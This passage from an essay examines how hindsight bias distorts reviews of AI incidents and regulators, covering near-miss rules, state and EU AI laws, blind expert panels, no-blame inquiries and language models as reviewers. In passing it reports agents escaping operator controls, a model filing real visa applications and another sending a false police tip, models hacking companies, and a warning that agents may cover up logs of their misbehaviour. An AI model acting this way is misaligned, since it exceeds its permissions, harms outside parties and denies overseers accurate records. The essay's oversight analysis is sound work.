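However, the federal definition of a near miss requires someone at the company to decide whether an event "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of agents breaking their operator's controls. They have to decide this when nothing bad has happened, and Dillon and Tinsley's experiments suggest that lucky escapes make people think the danger was small. A list of specific events, such as any unauthorised connection to the internet, would leave less to judgement.

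Rules on keeping data could also deprive reviewers of evidence they need. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers keep complete logs for an initial period, and for longer if an investigation requires it. They cite Anthropic, which stored users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. This protects privacy and saves storage. But if a company treats its test logs this way, after a few months it will have only the logs of runs in which something went wrong, and reviewers won't be able to tell how often the same warning sign appeared in uneventful runs. Keeping a random sample of uneventful logs, perhaps 1 in 1,000, would solve most of this problem.

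AI agents' logs do not show what the staff knew. To find that out, a reviewer needs the organisational records that Sidhu and colleagues list, such as those showing who approved a decision and how staff were supposed to raise concerns with their superiors.

### Foreseeability in AI law

*California SB 53* (2025) requires developers of the most advanced models to plan for "catastrophic risk". It defines this as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to a disaster, such as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same definition, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

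"Foreseeable" means that someone could have expected the harm, and "material" means that the risk was big enough to matter, but the definition gives no probability for either. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, New York's bill originally used a narrower test, under which the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. That would have been a poor test for rare disasters, because a precaution can be worthwhile even when the disaster is very unlikely. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing 100 deaths. If we value a life at $10 million, the expected loss is $1 million a year, so a precaution costing $500,000 is worthwhile if it removes most of the risk.

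The drawback of the "foreseeable and material" test is that hindsight can easily change the result. A judge whose estimate of the odds doubles after a disaster would put a 1 in 1,000 risk at about 1 in 500. That is still far from probable, but it could be enough to make the judge call an immaterial risk material, since nobody knows where the line is.

The definition also affects which disasters a company must report. In California, one type of "critical safety incident" is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. Read literally, this excludes a catastrophe that nobody could have foreseen, so a company could argue that a disaster was unforeseeable and that it therefore had no duty to report it under this heading. Hindsight bias would make that argument hard to believe.

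The European Union's AI Act uses foreseeability mostly to set duties that apply before an incident. Providers of high-risk systems must identify "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks", and the Act defines the systemic risks of general-purpose models partly by their "reasonably foreseeable negative effects". The word "reasonably" means that a company cannot excuse itself by saying it never thought of a risk that a competent developer would have foreseen.

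The Act's duty to report a "serious incident" depends instead on harm, such as a death, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property. Most of California's categories also require harm, but developers there must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), no escape by an AI agent has yet clearly met the reporting threshold in the American state laws.

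Requiring reports only when an incident causes harm builds outcome bias into the regulator's records. If agents at two companies escape in the same way and only one escape kills somebody, the regulator hears about that one within days and may never hear about the other. The regulator then cannot learn how often such escapes end harmlessly.

The law firm Morrison Foerster wrote in July 2026 that Illinois's SB 315 was the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028. New York dropped an audit requirement from its final law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The California Assembly had considered requiring audits from 2030.

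An audit adds a dated opinion from an outsider who does not know what will happen next. After a disaster, a reviewer can check whether the auditor noticed the problem, and whether auditors wrote the same thing about companies that had no disaster. This works only if auditors look for dangers. California's draft would have had them check whether companies followed their own safety protocols, which does not show whether the protocols were any good. Auditors may also learn to protect themselves by listing every conceivable risk, which would make their warnings nearly useless.

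### Methods that target the bias

The Duluth experiment and Fischhoff's own suggest that telling people to ignore the outcome does little. Having people explain how events could have gone otherwise has worked better. In 1977 Slovic and Fischhoff gave people the results of scientific studies and asked how likely the results were to recur. People who also had to explain how the opposite result could have happened showed less hindsight bias, though it did not disappear. Chen and colleagues did not test this remedy in their 2021 replication.

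Arkes and colleagues tested a similar remedy in 1988 with 194 neuropsychologists, who had to diagnose a patient. Some of those who knew the correct diagnosis also had to write down one reason why each possible diagnosis might be right, and fewer of them showed the bias. But Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker found in 2002 that people became more biased when they had to list ten ways an event could have turned out differently, apparently because they struggled to think of ten and concluded that the actual outcome had been hard to avoid. An inquiry should probably ask its members for two or three alternatives.

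In an outcome-blind review, assessors judge a decision without learning how it ended, which removes the source of hindsight bias. In 1991 Caplan, Posner and Cheney tested how much the outcome affects such judgments by asking 112 anaesthetists to rate the care in 21 cases in which a patient had been harmed. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent lowered the share of ratings that called the care appropriate by 31 percentage points.

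Hiding the ending is not enough if the reviewers have only one file, because they will guess why they are reading it. They need to see it among files of cases where nothing happened. The mixture creates a difficulty of its own. Suppose that reviewers know that one of 20 files ended in disaster, and they find a warning sign that is 18 times as common before disasters as in safe cases. They should put the chance that this is the failed file at

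18 ÷ (18 + 19) ≈ 49%.

If disasters really follow 1 case in 1,000, an official who saw the same sign should have put the chance at

18 ÷ (18 + 999) ≈ 1.8%.

The reviewers have made no mistake, but they are answering a different question. The organisers should therefore ask them what they would have done about each file, not which one failed, and tell them only what officials knew about how often disasters happen. Kreis's experiments suggest that reviewers will also have learned things since the disaster that blinding cannot remove.

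Writing down forecasts and thresholds beforehand protects against a different error, misremembering what people expected. The new state laws will produce some of these records. Companies in both states must publish how they set their thresholds for catastrophic risk, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, large developers in New York must also send the state a summary of their assessments of the risk from internal use, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

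These summaries will be much more useful if they contain numbers. In 1976, officials who called a pandemic "possible" had no estimate to revise when months passed without one. A company that writes "2% this quarter, and we will pause testing at 5%" gives reviewers a probability and a threshold to check. But there is little evidence that making a forecast reduces the forecaster's own hindsight bias, since Kneer and Skoczeń found only a small and statistically insignificant improvement. A company may also set its thresholds so high that it never has to act.

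Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, recommends a fourth method in *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error*. The investigator reconstructs the situation as it unfolded for the people in it, including what they could see at each moment, what else they were doing and what they were trying to achieve. Dekker warns against collecting scattered clues that form a pattern only once the outcome is known. He also distinguishes information that existed from information that people could realistically have noticed.

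*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected this in late September. It would be wrong to say that Anthropic knew about the tip in July, but fair to ask why it took about two months to find out.

Dekker's method rests more on the experience of accident investigators than on experiments. It can also excuse too much, because almost any decision looks sensible if an investigator describes the pressures behind it in enough detail. OpenAI's executives, for example, had a release schedule to meet when they set aside their employees' warning. Reconstruction explains why they did so, but a reviewer still needs a standard for judging the decision. When an incident involves AI agents, the records may also be false. METR warned in October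 that agents could cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, so companies should protect the tools that record what agents do as carefully as any other security system.

### A review of an AI regulator

Suppose that in March a company tells an AI regulator that one of its agents reached the internet without permission. The regulator asks for a written explanation and closes the file. In September agents from the same company shut down a hospital's computers, and newspapers say that the regulator ignored a clear warning. By March the regulator had received 300 similar reports, none of which had led to serious harm. A fair review could go like this.

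1. An investigator from outside the regulator copies all 300 earlier files and the March file before interviewing anyone.
2. A small team reconstructs what officials knew in March, how many staff they had and what they had the power to order. It ends each file on the day the regulator closed it and removes the names.
3. The team mixes the March file with 19 of the others, chosen at random, and sends all 20 to 40 experts. An expert who recognises a case leaves the panel.
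4. The experts say what the regulator should have done in each case, choosing from a list of actions with their costs. They also estimate the chance of serious harm, and give one reason why it might happen and one why it might not.
5. After recording their answers, the experts learn what happened in September. They may change their estimates, but have to say which piece of evidence they now read differently.
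6. Engineers who know the outcome work out whether an inspection in March would have prevented the attack.
7. The investigator looks for questions that the regulator could have asked cheaply and did not.

If 30 of the 40 experts would have inspected the company in the March case, and only a few would have done so in the others, the regulator missed a warning that stood out. If only five would have inspected it, the decision was reasonable. If most experts would have ordered inspections in nearly all 20 cases, the regulator's general policy was too lax, and the policy would deserve that criticism even if the hospital had never lost its computers.

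The panel needs to be fairly large. If seven out of ten experts favoured an inspection, the true share among all such experts could plausibly be from 35% to 93%. If 28 out of 40 did, the range would be about 53% to 83%.

The regulator might cite its 300 harmless reports as good reason to relax, but they were too few to show that inspections were a waste of money. Suppose an inspection costs $50,000 and has a 25% chance of preventing a $100 million disaster if one is coming. It is then worth the cost if at least 1 report in 500 would otherwise lead to such a disaster. At exactly that rate, there would still be about a 55% chance of seeing 300 reports in a row without a disaster.

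The last step is necessary because a blind panel can judge only what is in the files. Japan's nuclear regulator would have done well in a blind review of its 2007 files, since it had not obtained the tsunami calculation that would have made the files alarming.

### Learning without blame

The review above could lead to someone's dismissal. Aviation mostly keeps its accident investigations separate from decisions like that. Under international rules, the investigations are only meant to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame or liability. In the United States, lawyers in suits for damages cannot use the NTSB's final reports as evidence, though they can use the facts its staff collect. The FAA also normally waives the penalty for pilots who report their own accidental violations within ten days, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident.

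The argument for this approach is that people who expect punishment hide things. Hindsight bias strengthens the argument, because even someone who acted reasonably has grounds to fear an unfair verdict. Hoefer points out that a candid report on an AI incident records what engineers knew and when, which is the information a plaintiff or prosecutor wants.

Companies also consider how much it costs to report a near miss. If a hidden near miss has a 10% chance of being discovered and the fine for hiding it is $1 million, hiding it costs $100,000 on average. A company that cares only about money will report only if reporting costs less than that. Kara's safe harbour would lower the cost of reporting, and a larger fine or better detection would raise the cost of hiding.

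Critics object that a no-blame inquiry can shield firms that were plainly negligent. If investigators blame "the system", the executive who overruled a warning keeps his job and the victims have less evidence to use in court. The danger is greater when the regulator has been too close to the industry, because both benefit from a report that names nobody. AI companies have not earned much trust in how they disclose incidents. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month before telling the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics website, and then emailed a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked.

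Most of this conflict disappears if the protection covers only what people tell investigators. Emails, logs and risk assessments that existed before the inquiry should stay available to courts, so that a company cannot make an embarrassing memo unusable by giving it to investigators. The protection should also have a deadline and exclude anyone who concealed the incident. Some conflict remains, because an engineer's protected testimony may be the only evidence that an executive ignored her warnings. Courts could then punish him only by using that testimony, which would discourage other engineers from speaking to investigators.

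An inquiry that excludes blame can still be specific and severe. The NTSB put the FAA first in its list of causes of the Potomac collision, partly because it is independent of the FAA. AI regulators need an equally independent investigator. New York's new oversight office will receive both incident reports and companies' risk summaries, so it will hold most of the evidence against itself if it misses a warning.

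Excluding blame from a review does not remove hindsight bias. Investigators who think the last accident was obvious may still recommend expensive protection against an exact repeat and overlook equally likely dangers.

### A standard that changes within months

In AI, what a competent engineer could foresee can change between an incident and the first hearing, whereas in aviation it was much the same in December 2018 as in January. Hoefer describes another of Anthropic's models, which was supposed to practise on a copy of a US government form. When the copy did not load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there, some in May 2026 and some in August.

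In May, a developer could still have argued that it had little reason to expect an agent to go from a test onto a live website, though METR's list of incidents made this a weak argument. By August, every developer had read OpenAI's July announcement about Hugging Face, a much worse case. The same lapse in monitoring therefore deserves more blame in August than in May. A reviewer in 2028 may well remember only that both lapses happened in 2026, and judge the May lapse by what people learned in July.

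Regulators could prevent this by keeping a public, dated list, updated monthly, of what tests and incidents had shown about AI agents. Reviewers would then judge a decision by the list as it stood when the decision was made. The list would be useful even if incomplete, because nobody could add a forgotten warning to it after a disaster.

Rapid change also weakens a regulator's excuse for relying on an old safety test. A regulator that knows models improve within months can foresee that a test from last year is out of date, even if it cannot foresee what a new test would find. It may reasonably be surprised by a particular break-in, but not by the models having become more capable.

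### Language models as reviewers

An AI incident can leave more records than people have time to read, so reviewers will probably rely on language models, as METR's investigators did at OpenAI. If a model was trained after a disaster, its training data usually includes accounts of it. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts (2025)* explains that such models absorb "retrospective narratives written after the occurrence of the event". When asked for a forecast based on evidence from before the disaster, the model may repeat the outcome given in those accounts.

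*HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) tested 15 models from seven companies for hindsight bias. The models saw American economic data for a particular month and predicted what would happen next, with the date hidden, shown, or replaced by a false one. When the date was shown, all six models from 2026 became more pessimistic about crisis months, such as September 2008, compared with calm ones. They also made more pessimistic predictions from an ordinary month's data when it was labeled with a crisis date. Four of the five models from 2025 showed these effects, but none of the three from 2024 for which Jia could measure them did.

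The models may simply be using facts they were supposed to ignore, which is not quite the same as hindsight bias in people. But the effect on a review is the same, because the model makes the disaster look more predictable than it was.

Telling the model to forget does not work well. Jia cites a study by Li and colleagues in which models told to disregard everything after a certain date still showed a 52% performance gap compared with models that really did not know. Asking for several estimates does not reliably correct the bias either, according to *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments (2026)*.

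*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation* (2026) offers a more promising method, in which a model queries a copy of itself that has not seen the biasing information. This could help if the outcome appears only in the case file, but not if the model learned about the disaster in training, because every copy has the same training.

A model whose training ended before the disaster avoids this problem. Jia mentions several projects that train models only on text from before a chosen date. Building one for a single inquiry would be expensive, but a regulator could require developers to keep old versions of their models. A version from early June 2026 could review OpenAI's security alert of 27 June without any information about the break-in two weeks later, if it had no internet access.

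Reviewers would have to check the model's actual knowledge cutoff. In Jia's tests, this was up to eight months earlier than the date the company gave. A model with a stated cutoff of June 2026 may therefore have little information about that spring, when some of the best warnings appeared. It would then rate the break-in as less foreseeable than a well-informed official would have, and the review would be too lenient on the regulator. Jia's full test costs about $19 to $30 for a mid-priced commercial model, so an inquiry can easily afford to run something similar. The inquiry should also give the model the public evidence that officials had at the time.

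The inquiry could then add an older model to the blind review by the 40 experts. Unlike them, it could assess even a famous disaster without recognising it. But 40 answers from one model are much closer to a single opinion than to 40 independent ones, and an older model may estimate risk poorly for reasons unrelated to hindsight. The inquiry should first test it on many earlier warnings, most of them false alarms, and check whether the events it rates as 5% likely happen about 5% of the time.
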